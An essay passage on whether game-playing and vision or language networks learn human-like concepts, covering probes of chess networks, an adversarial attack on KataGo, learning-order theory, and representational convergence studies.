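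People can fail in a related way. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed chess players a position with two solutions, a familiar mate and a shorter, less familiar one. Many players found the familiar mate and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of their first idea. Experience with ordinary positions hinders both these players and Leela's network in unusual ones, but the players never noticed the better move, whereas the network finds it and then drops it. A researcher who had discovered only the network's look-ahead would therefore have predicted the wrong move.

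### Do the deeper layers become alien?

In Leela, the late layers' preferences still make sense in terms of king safety and threats. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov and colleagues reached a much less reassuring conclusion about a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from scratch, as AlphaZero did, but the study can still show whether human concepts survive in the deep layers of a strong network.

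The team chose six strategic themes from a set of 1,500 positions that chess experts had sorted by theme. One is the knight outpost, where a knight stands deep in the opponent's half with a pawn protecting it. They trained probes to tell positions with a given theme from positions without it, at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers, but was typically between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Guessing would presumably get 50%, since the probes learned from matched pairs of positions with and without the theme. On the scale that McGrath and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0, accuracy fell from 0.7 to between 0 and 0.3.

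The team concludes that "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens". But a failed probe doesn't show what the layer contains instead. As with the concepts that fade in AlphaZero's later layers, the network may have used the information and then dropped it because the remaining layers don't need it.

In Leela, for example, Cruz found that probes for future moves improve through most of the network and then suddenly get much worse at the last layer. He suggests that the output relies on the next move and has no use for the later ones. Patching experiments show that the network uses information about future moves a few layers earlier, so someone who probed only the last layer might wrongly conclude that Leela doesn't represent those moves, or does so in some alien form. People do something similar, since a player who has decided to move a rook can pick it up without going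 back over the reasons.

The early-layer scores may also be less impressive than they look. The network takes as input the position as a string of text, followed by a candidate move, and two of the three kinds of probe used only the activations belonging to the move. In the early layers, those activations probably still contain a lot of information about which move it is. One of the themes is advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn, so if the network's chosen move pushes the a-pawn, a probe could identify the theme almost from the move alone. In later layers, the same activations have to produce an estimate of how good the move is, so they could lose information about which move it is. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with probes on the raw input or on an untrained network, which would have helped to check this.

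Their third probe read the activations for the whole text, and its accuracy also fell with depth. This counts against the idea that the concepts had merely moved from the candidate move to another part of the text. But even on standard positions, this probe was the least accurate of the three, at 57% to 67%, so it might have missed a lot.

The study includes no experiment that erases a concept from an early layer to see whether the network's moves depend on it, the kind of test that Elazar and colleagues ran on another network. If the moves didn't depend on the concept, the case for an alien mechanism would be stronger. The steering result in Leela is weak evidence against such a mechanism, since a direction based on a human formula for threats changed the choice of move as late as layer 13. But Leela is a different network from the one in this study and was trained differently.

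### The same ideas on an unfamiliar board

Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the concepts carry over to Chess960. In this variant, the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements, so players can't rely on memorised openings. The rules for winning and nearly all the strategic ideas stay the same. Experts with ratings above 2200 labelled 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each theme. The team then took probes that had learned from standard positions and applied them to the new ones. These are the results for the most accurate kind of probe:

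| Theme | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The study describes the drop as 10% to 20%, but its figures show accuracy falling by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe, with an average of about 7.6. Accuracy in the table stays above 70% for every theme, so most of what the probes picked up in standard chess still works when the opening is unfamiliar.

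The team interprets the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks real understanding of the concepts. But part of the drop may come from the probes. They were trained on standard positions, so they could have picked up features that correlate with a theme only in standard chess. The two sets of positions also came from different sources, and two groups of experts may judge "control of the centre" differently. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did even worse on several themes, but they had only 240 training positions.

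According to the study, the network performs at a rating of about 2750 in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Human masters can't rely on their opening knowledge in Chess960 either, and the chunking experiments suggest that some of their skill depends on familiar arrangements of pieces, but they still play above amateur level. The network therefore seems to depend on familiar positions more heavily than a strong player does. It never had to deal with shuffled pieces in training, though, and this experiment doesn't show whether a network trained by self-play would struggle as much.

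### A blind spot in Go

Chess960 positions are merely unusual, but in Go, researchers have trained programs to search for positions that a strong opponent will misjudge. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. KataGo is an open-source program that learns mainly by self-play and is much stronger than any person. The attacker ended up winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

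Human amateurs easily beat the attacker. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges whether certain groups of stones are safe once the opponent has encircled them. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays high until it is too late to save the group, although an amateur would see the danger. Giving KataGo more time to search reduced the problem but did not remove it. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs that the attacker had never played. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to beat such programs in this way without help from a computer.

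This failure is better evidence of how KataGo works than any number of moves that match people's. A person decides whether a group is safe by applying a rule that works for groups of any shape. KataGo's judgements match that rule in almost every normal game, so nobody noticed the difference for years. But they differ from it in positions that are simple for people, so KataGo must be computing something else. As with ladders, the program's strength elsewhere did not guarantee a skill that people learn early.

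One could reasonably object that the contest was unfair, because the attacker could play an enormous number of games against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. Nobody has been able to search for a human player's weaknesses like that, and optical illusions show that people have blind spots too, so we can't conclude that people have no comparable failures. But this doesn't make KataGo's failure any more human, because even players who aren't experts can see through the attack.

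Later attempts to fix the problem have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first, already used by KataGo's developers, was to add hand-made examples of the dangerous positions to its training. The second was to train the attacker and the defender in repeated rounds, each against the other's latest version. The third was to train a new Go program with a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one.

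The defended programs seem to have learned to recognise more of the dangerous cases rather than the general rule about when a group is safe. If they had learned the rule, those variations should have failed along with the original. The transformer's failure also makes it less likely that the blind spot comes from how convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points. Self-play is a more likely source, because two copies of the same program share the same misjudgement, so neither tends to steer the game towards positions that would expose it.

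## Why would a network's learning resemble a person's?

AlphaZero's network learned about material before king safety, roughly as a chess beginner does. Shared thinking could explain this, although KataGo's blind spot shows that a program can match people's judgements for years and still compute something different. The order could also come from the game itself, the way networks learn, the tree search, or the fact that people invented chess. Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they predict different things about other learners and other games.

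### What wins games at each level

Material is an obvious thing to learn first because a player with an extra queen usually wins, and a network can count pieces with a simple weighted sum of its inputs. King safety is harder to learn because it depends on how the pieces combine. For example, a missing pawn in front of the king may be fatal while the opponent has a queen but harmless once the queens are gone.

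Self-play may strengthen this effect. In AlphaZero's earliest games, neither side knows how to attack an exposed king, so king safety probably has little influence on who wins. An extra queen, however, helps even a player who moves almost at random. As the players improve, different features would predict the result, and the network's evaluation would change accordingly. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues find it plausible that a player must have a basic idea of what the pieces are worth before learning that it helps to have mobile ones.

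To test whether chess itself explains the order in which a network learns concepts, researchers could take self-play games from each stage of training and measure how well each concept predicts the results. If king safety began to predict results shortly before the network gave it weight, the game would explain the order, and other learners that practised against equals would probably learn in the same order. McGrath and colleagues' regression can't settle the question, because it predicts the network's estimates for positions from human games, not the results of the network's own games.

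But usefulness is only part of the explanation. Ladders can decide a game of Go, yet AlphaGo Zero learned them late. The learner must also be able to pick up the idea, which depends on how it learns.

### Strong patterns first

Gradient descent can itself favour some patterns over others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed this mathematically for deep linear networks, which have several layers but omit the simple rule that normally follows each one, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without that rule, the layers together can compute only what a single layer could, but they learn it differently.

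*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), a later paper by the same team, gives an example of such patterns. A network receives the name of a living thing (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and must predict its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim. One broad pattern in the data separates animals from plants, and finer ones separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the data into these patterns and gives each a strength *s*. The broad pattern is stronger because it accounts for more of the data.

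Let *u* be how much of a pattern the network has learned, starting near 0 and ending at *s*. In a network with two layers of weights,

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

Here *t* is training time and τ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The factor (*s* − *u*) is what the network still has to learn. The factor *u* appears because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights. A pattern that the network has barely started to learn therefore grows slowly at first, then faster as *u* increases. This early growth is exponential, at a rate proportional to *s*, so the network learns strong patterns sooner.

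If *u* starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of *s* is approximately

*t* ≈ (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

If ε is 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes (τ/4) × ln 400, or about 1.5τ, while one of strength 1 takes τ × ln 100, or about 4.6τ. The logarithm changes little, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

By the time the network has learned the stronger pattern, it has learned 17% of the weaker one. A network with a single layer of weights lacks the factor *u* and would have learned 78% of each pattern after the same 1.5τ. The data are identical in the two cases, so the strict order comes from having more than one layer. The order also depends on small starting weights. With ε at 0.0001, the network would have learned 2% of the weaker pattern when it finished the stronger one.

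Saxe and colleagues connect this with child development. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and they sometimes hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. Unlike a single-layer network, the deep linear network goes through something similar. For a while, its prediction that a salmon can fly gets stronger, because it has learned what animals have in common but not yet what separates birds from fish.

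Material might play the same role in chess as the distinction between animals and plants does here. A network that has learned only this broad pattern would overvalue an extra piece when its king is in danger, much as Kramnik said AlphaZero's early checkpoints did. But this is only an analogy, since the mathematics assumes uncorrelated inputs and a fixed set of data, whereas the features of a chess position are correlated and AlphaZero's data change as it improves. Saxe and colleagues did find similar learning curves in a simulated non-linear network, but they warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

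Even so, the result makes a human-like order of learning weaker evidence of human-like thought. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by two tables of numbers, yet it learns in a sequence familiar from child psychology. The shared order might reflect a shared mechanism if the brain also learns by gradually correcting its errors through layers of neurons. But knowing how both learners adjust their connections would tell us little about how either chooses a move.

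### Do different learners share an order?

If the data alone determined the order in which things are learned, every competent learner would follow the same order. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) tested this with image recognition. They trained 27 copies of a network called ResNet-50 to label photographs, starting each copy from different random weights. At various points in training, they counted how many copies labelled each photograph correctly.

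If each copy got half the photographs right and the copies had learned independently, 13 or 14 of the 27 would get a typical photograph right. Instead, for most photographs, either nearly all the copies were right or nearly none were, so the copies were learning the same examples at about the same time.

Hacohen and colleagues compared different architectures by scoring each photograph on how early the networks learned it. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. ResNet-50's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of DenseNet, another architecture, and 0.87 with those of a third, AlexNet. AlexNet was much weaker, with a final error rate of 45% compared with 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the examples AlexNet could learn, then went on to harder ones.

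The team also tried AdaBoost, which adds up many simple classifiers and isn't a neural network. On another set of images, the order in which AdaBoost learned the images had a correlation of only 0.35 with a convolutional network's order. When the team replaced the raw pixels with activations from a network already trained to recognise images, AdaBoost became far more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. A learner can therefore get better at a task without learning examples in the order that neural networks do.

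Hacohen and colleagues found that neural networks didn't learn examples in a common order when classifying artificial images of coloured stripes or memorising photographs with random labels. They conclude that the shared order found in other cases comes from the combination of neural networks and natural data.

This makes a detailed match between AlphaZero and people more informative than it would be if every competent learner followed the same path. But the study ranks thousands of individual photographs, a much finer comparison than "material before king safety". Two learners could disagree about most photographs and still both start with the most obvious distinction. The study also had no human learners. A closer test for chess would use self-play to train a program that isn't a neural network and check whether it also starts with material.

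*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect networks to learn roughly in order from simple rules to complex ones. It treats learning as data compression, in which the best rule minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and record whatever it fails to predict. As an invented example, suppose that a rule for counting material takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per game unexplained, while a rule that includes king safety takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The simple rule gives the smaller total for up to 5,000 games, and the complex one does after that.

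On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks given increasing amounts of data moved through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor. The result is about the amount of data, not the length of training, but for AlphaZero both increase together because it keeps generating new games.

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* summarises a finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that a network's predictions early in training look much like those of a linear classifier, and that it learns more complex functions later. This fits AlphaZero well, since it learns to count material early and counting material takes only a weighted sum.

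*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that researchers use several definitions of "simple" that aren't equivalent. The rule that learners start with simple things predicts a human-like order only if the same things are simple for people and networks. Ladders, for example, are simple for a person but complicated for a convolutional network.

### How deep the search can go

Kramnik's impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play may have a separate cause. McGrath and colleagues think positional skill has to wait until the policy rules out enough bad moves for the tree search to look far ahead. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over *k* moves in every position, *N* simulated lines can cover all sequences up to a depth of about

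*d* = ln *N* / ln *k*

With 800 lines, the search depth *d* is just under 2 if the search considers 30 moves in each position, and about 6 if it considers three. The real search is less even than this calculation assumes and goes deeper along promising lines.

Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that changing the search would change the order. If AlphaZero searched more lines per move, it should develop positional skill after fewer training steps, while concepts that need little look-ahead should appear at about the same time as before. The increase would have to be large, since going from 800 to 3,200 lines raises *d* only from 6.1 to 7.3 when there are three plausible moves. McGrath and colleagues used 800 lines throughout their training runs, so their data don't test the prediction.

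A network's learning may resemble a person's because any player with limited time for calculation has to learn which moves to ignore. If so, the resemblance is little evidence that networks and people share concepts.

### A game that people made

People invented chess and revised it over centuries, presumably keeping rules that suited the way they think. The queen, for example, acquired its present range only in the fifteenth century. Players have since spent hundreds of years developing concepts to fit these rules, and the best players find many of the moves that AlphaZero prefers. It would be surprising if a strong chess network contained none of their concepts.

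The chess findings may not extend to other subjects. Nobody designed proteins or the weather to suit human thinking, so a network that predicts them well might need concepts that people lack. If so, chess is an unusually favourable place to look for human concepts in a network.

The objection that people invented chess applies less to the order of learning. The inventors chose the rules, but they didn't choose the order in which players would discover their consequences. Some of those consequences still make little sense to anyone, such as winning moves in tables of solved endgames that have no apparent reason behind them except that they work. People invented Go too, but AlphaGo Zero didn't learn ladders early, as people do.

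One way to test the objection is to change the rules. McGrath and colleagues mention that DeepMind has used AlphaZero to try out small rule changes proposed by Kramnik, but the resulting games are probably too close to ordinary chess to settle the matter. A more informative test would be to generate playable rules at random and have people and networks learn the same new game. Nobody would have fitted such a game to human tastes, and the human players would have no coaches or books.

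### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Perhaps human concepts suit chess because good concepts are much the same everywhere. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a general version of this idea. His *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) makes one claim about the world and another about learners.

The claim about the world is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but an engineer can predict how it will push a piston from little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth identifies such summaries with the high-level concepts people use. The claim about learners, in his words, is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same" concepts. In his slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he adds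 that short summaries must be available fairly often, or science couldn't work as it does.

The idea carries over fairly well to chess, which isn't a physical system, if "far away" means many moves later. Most pieces will soon move to other squares, but an extra rook is likely to matter for the rest of the game. The material balance reduces a position with up to 32 pieces to five numbers, which are the differences between the two sides' counts of each type of piece other than the king. Computing these numbers should help a learner predict the result.

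The weaker reading of the hypothesis is that human concepts are useful, so other learners will often find them. The stronger reading is that they are close to the only good ones, so other learners will find little else. The probing results support the weaker reading for chess, but they can't establish the stronger one, because nobody could have probed for concepts that people can't form.

Even two very similar learners don't have to represent what they learn in the same way. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of deep linear networks on the same task and compared which items each network represented as similar. When both networks started from small random weights, they ended up with nearly identical patterns of similarity, although their individual neurons responded differently. When they started from large random weights, the patterns differed, even though both networks had learned to give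 the same outputs.

Mathematically, two networks must share these patterns if each solves the task with the smallest possible weights, and networks that start with small weights learn solutions close to that. Other researchers have found that people and monkeys have similar patterns in parts of the brain that recognise objects. Saxe and colleagues speculate that this might be because both brains find efficient solutions to a similar task. So Wentworth may be right about efficient learners, even if his claim doesn't hold for every learner that succeeds at a task.

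The hypothesis also doesn't predict the order in which a network learns concepts. A network that learned king safety first and material last could still end up with the same concepts as a person. AlphaZero's human-like order of learning therefore adds little support for the hypothesis beyond what the concepts in the finished network provide.

### What a resemblance is worth

A resemblance is evidence of human-like thinking only if it would be less likely without such thinking. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a network thinks in a human-like way, and *E* an observation about how it learns. Then

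odds of *H* after *E* = odds of *H* before *E* × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the argument, and each row starts from a 50% belief in *H*.

| Observation | Chance if human-like | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns material first | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
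| Learns ladders late | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 11% |
| Makes an odd mistake typical of novices | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |

Learning about material first is almost no evidence that a network learns like a person, because nearly every good learner would start there. Learning ladders late is much stronger evidence against it, because a human-like learner would rarely do so. A resemblance can also be strong evidence if few other kinds of learner would show it, but one that looks rare may turn out to be common. The false belief about the salmon might seem distinctively childlike, for example, but a deep linear network makes the same error.

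The result also depends on the alternative hypothesis. A learner that picked up the six concepts in a random order would start with material one time in six. Compared with that, the likelihood ratio for the first row is 5.7, so the fact that AlphaZero learned material first is evidence against a random order, but it doesn't help to decide between human-like thinking and ordinary competence.

Several weak resemblances between how a network and a person learn chess can't be treated as independent evidence, because they may have the same cause. If the game itself makes both learn about material first, it may also make both learn about king safety and mobility later, so the three resemblances could amount to only one piece of evidence.

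The ladder result is less decisive than the table suggests. A human-like learner without a teacher might also learn ladders late. If the chance of that were 20% rather than 5%, the belief would fall only to 33%. AlphaGo Zero's behaviour is also only indirect evidence about a chess network. Still, this exception deserves more attention than another example of a concept that both people and networks find useful.

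### Performance and competence

The table treats behaviour as evidence about thinking, but behaviour also depends on circumstances. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what a mind knows or can compute) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). A chess player who knows what a fork is may miss one when short of time. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking when their strange failures reveal a deep difference from people and when they are superficial.

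Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou tested people on "fooling images", which look meaningless or abstract to people but which a computer confidently labels as, say, a strawberry or a peacock. People probably wouldn't use those labels if they could choose any words, but the computer had to choose from a limited list. The researchers therefore gave people similar options and asked them to pick the label that the computer had chosen. According to Johns Hopkins University's *Study Finds That Humans Can Think Like Computers* (2019), people could do this. Part of the apparent difference between people and the machine therefore came from the answers each was allowed to give.

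Comparisons between networks and people in chess and Go have similar problems. A network without search should compete with a person who gets only a glance at the board, not with one who has ten minutes to think. When Maia-2 blundered despite having the information it needed, its performance understated its competence. By contrast, KataGo's good performance in ordinary games hid its poor grasp of when a group is safe.

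Researchers could use the distinction to excuse any failure. Before calling a failure superficial, they should name the constraint that causes it and show that the failure disappears without it. Extra search reduced ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders and KataGo's blind spot but removed neither, so limited search can't be the whole cause of either.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner observes that critics scrutinise what machines do much more closely than the human performance they use as a standard. The result is a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", in which they score nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. A critic would show this bias by contrasting AlphaGo Zero's slow progress with an imaginary beginner who works out ladders without help, or by assuming that strong players choose every move by sound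 reasoning. Many of the strong players in Bilalić's experiment missed a shorter mate because they had already found a familiar one.

But Buckner's warning doesn't explain away KataGo's blind spot, because the human standard in that case is only an ordinary amateur.

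## Do networks become more or less human-like as they grow stronger?

KataGo's blind spot could be a flaw that a larger or better-trained network would lose, or it could be typical of programs that are much stronger than human players. The argument from chess to intelligible AI depends on which is true, because its conclusion is about future systems, or any "sufficiently large" network.

"Large" can refer to a network's number of parameters, the amount of training it has had, or its resulting skill. These usually increase together, but they don't have to. AlphaZero's network played far better after a million training steps than after 16,000, with the same number of parameters. The program also gets stronger if its tree search explores more lines before each move, even though the network stays the same.

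*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* followed networks of one size through training, so its results cannot show what happens when a network gets bigger. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves slightly more often than the smaller one, but it also trained for much longer, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. A direct test would be to train AlphaZero-style networks of several sizes on the same number of games and run the same probes on each. Comparing networks of different sizes that had reached the same Elo rating would then separate the effect of size from that of skill.

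### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, conjectured that as models get stronger, they become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Evan Hubinger described this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after a long exchange with Olah, but warned that the account was his own interpretation.

| Part of the curve | Olah's explanation | Evidence that would fit |
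|---|---|---|
| First fall | A very simple model has a few coefficients that anyone can read. A somewhat stronger one lacks the capacity for the concepts it needs and relies on confused substitutes. | Parts of the network respond to mixtures of things that nobody can name. |
| Rise | More powerful models can express clear concepts like ours. | Human concepts become easier to find and explain more of what the network does. |
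| Second fall | Beyond roughly human level, the concepts are still clear but increasingly alien. | Parts of the network have a consistent role, but human concepts explain less and less. |

Rohin Shah predicts that AI systems will first learn the features people use and later go beyond them, which matches that curve from the rise onwards.

The second fall is hard to detect, because a probe for human concepts would score low whether the network's own concepts were confused or clear but alien. Researchers would have to find parts of the network that each do one consistent thing, then show that people can't describe what those parts do in familiar terms. The rise and fall of the threats score in AlphaZero looks like the last two parts of the curve, but the network may have merged threats into its overall evaluation.

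Olah based the rising part on experience with image-recognition networks. His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. But InceptionV1 has about 7 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, so the example contradicts the rise if "capacity" means the number of parameters. It fits better if "capacity" means skill, or perhaps depth, since InceptionV1 has more layers.

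Hubinger doubted the second fall. He thought it came from assuming that a person interprets networks without help. A person helped by AI systems, he thought, might keep up for much longer.

### Do stronger networks become more alike?

The best-known argument for the rising part of the curve comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that as networks improve, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. This resembles Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis but makes a more specific prediction about scale.

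They give three reasons. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so training on many tasks leaves fewer options. A larger network is more likely to be capable of expressing the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend to find simple fits to their data, and the team expects this tendency to get stronger with size.

To compare a vision model with a language model, the team took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model processed the pictures and the language model the captions. For each item *i*, they found the *k* other items that each model represented as most similar to it, and counted how many were on both lists:

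*s* = (1/*n*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

*A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the two lists of neighbours, and *n* is the number of items. With *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, by chance. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain. A separate comparison of 78 vision models found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

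None of this shows directly that networks become more like people, since they could all converge on something that isn't human-like. Huh and colleagues do offer some evidence about people, including a study of colour. Models that learned only which colour words occur near each other in text arranged the colours roughly as human perception does.

### How much of the convergence is real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of the trend to how researchers measured it. Similarity measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items give two unrelated models higher scores if their layers contain more numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score.

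Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then finding a threshold τ that scores on the shuffled data rarely exceeded. If the original score *s* is above τ, the corrected score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models agree more about which items are close to each other, but not about the overall arrangement.

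Other researchers disagree about this distinction. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model. Better models shared more of these links even after the correction, so the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. This agreement was much weaker when the links also had to be similar in length. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, which would leave the question open.

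A more serious problem is that 1,024 pictures is a small set. If it contains only a few cars, both models will list them as neighbours of any other car because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the comparison set to 15 million items. The vision model could then find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly large sets.

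When the team counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score for vision and language stayed stable. So the models agree about broad categories but not about finer distinctions within them. Lengthening the captions to as many as 500 words didn't close the gap. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, and on one measure of overall similarity it reached only 51% to 58% of the level found between vision models.

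Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer language models, and found that it levelled off on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Extrapolating the old trend predicted the new models' agreement with vision less accurately than guessing their average would have.

But this may depend on the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models from older and newer families. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With detailed captions that people had written for the purpose, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after the team shortened these captions to a tenth of their length. A language model's mathematics score was not significantly related to its agreement with the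 vision model. The team again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so the result supports the trend for broad categories but doesn't resolve the objection about finer distinctions.

Even perfect agreement would leave open what a network's representations mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. The chess probes had a similar problem, since a probe for threats may partly measure mobility.

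Huh and colleagues apply the hypothesis only to systems that perform well on many tasks. They warn that a system with one purpose may find shortcuts, or even useful representations "detached from reality". AlphaZero's chess network has one purpose, so even if the hypothesis is right, it gives no particular reason to expect bigger chess networks to become more human-like. If they became less human-like, the hypothesis could still be right about general-purpose systems.

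### Vision models that stopped becoming more human-like

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared vision networks directly with people. It used the answers of 5,301 people who had looked at three pictures at a time and chosen the odd one out. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about some sets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of this disagreement, the best possible prediction would match only about 67% of their choices, compared with 33% for guessing. For each network, the team found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's choice.

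The networks' agreement with people was almost unrelated to their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs (*r* = 0.099), or to their number of parameters. Their training data and training objective made more difference. The team then fitted a linear transformation to each network's activations to bring its answers closer to people's, and tested it on other pictures. After this adjustment, networks trained on pictures with text, or on a very large collection of labelled pictures, agreed with people 60% to 61.5% of the time. The picture-and-text networks reached similar levels even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data of the same kind seems unlikely to close the remaining gap.

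Similarity to the brain shows a clearer turning point. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examined how well networks' activations predict the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the responses better until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the responses. Beyond it, more accurate networks predicted them less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects more accurately than people do, predicted the responses no better than a network from 2019.

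The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that help identify the object, then calculated which parts most affected each network's answer. Here too, agreement between people and networks first rose with accuracy and then fell. Some of the more accurate networks relied on backgrounds and even watermarks.

Linsley and colleagues measured similarity to people and monkeys, which isn't the same as interpretability, though their result resembles the last two parts of Olah's curve. A network that identifies an object by a watermark is unlike a person, but anyone who notices the trick can understand it. Greater skill also doesn't have to cause the decline. When the team trained networks to rely on the parts people had marked, the networks became better at predicting the neurons' responses. Among the more accurate networks, neither the number of parameters nor any other design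 choice explained why some predicted those responses better than others.

Other results are less discouraging. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that similarity to the brain levelled off as models and data sets grew, while similarity in behaviour kept improving. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), a forerunner of the study by Linsley and colleagues, also notes that scale has made networks behave more like people in some experiments. These findings don't necessarily contradict the odd-one-out results, because a network may mislabel the same pictures as people do but disagree with them about which pictures are similar. In chess, too, the strongest versions of Leela matched people's moves most often, but this doesn't show that they had the most human-like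 concepts.

### Perfect play without reasons

Perfect play is the highest possible level of skill, and computers have already reached it in endgames with few pieces. An endgame database lists every position with a given set of pieces and the result if both sides play perfectly. A program builds it backwards, marking every checkmate, then the positions from which a player can force one of those checkmates, and so on until there is nothing left to mark. The program uses no chess concepts, so any reason for a move in the database must come from the game itself.

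Some moves have a good explanation. Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, Black has a king on e7, and it is White's turn. White has six legal moves. Moving the king to e5 wins, and the other five only draw. A chess player can explain why. After the king moves to e5, the two kings face each other with one square between them, which players call "taking the opposition", and Black has to give way. If Black's king steps to one side, White's king advances on the other and clears a path for the pawn to become a queen. If White pushes the pawn first, Black's king gets in front of it and stays there. The same idea explains many entries in the database.

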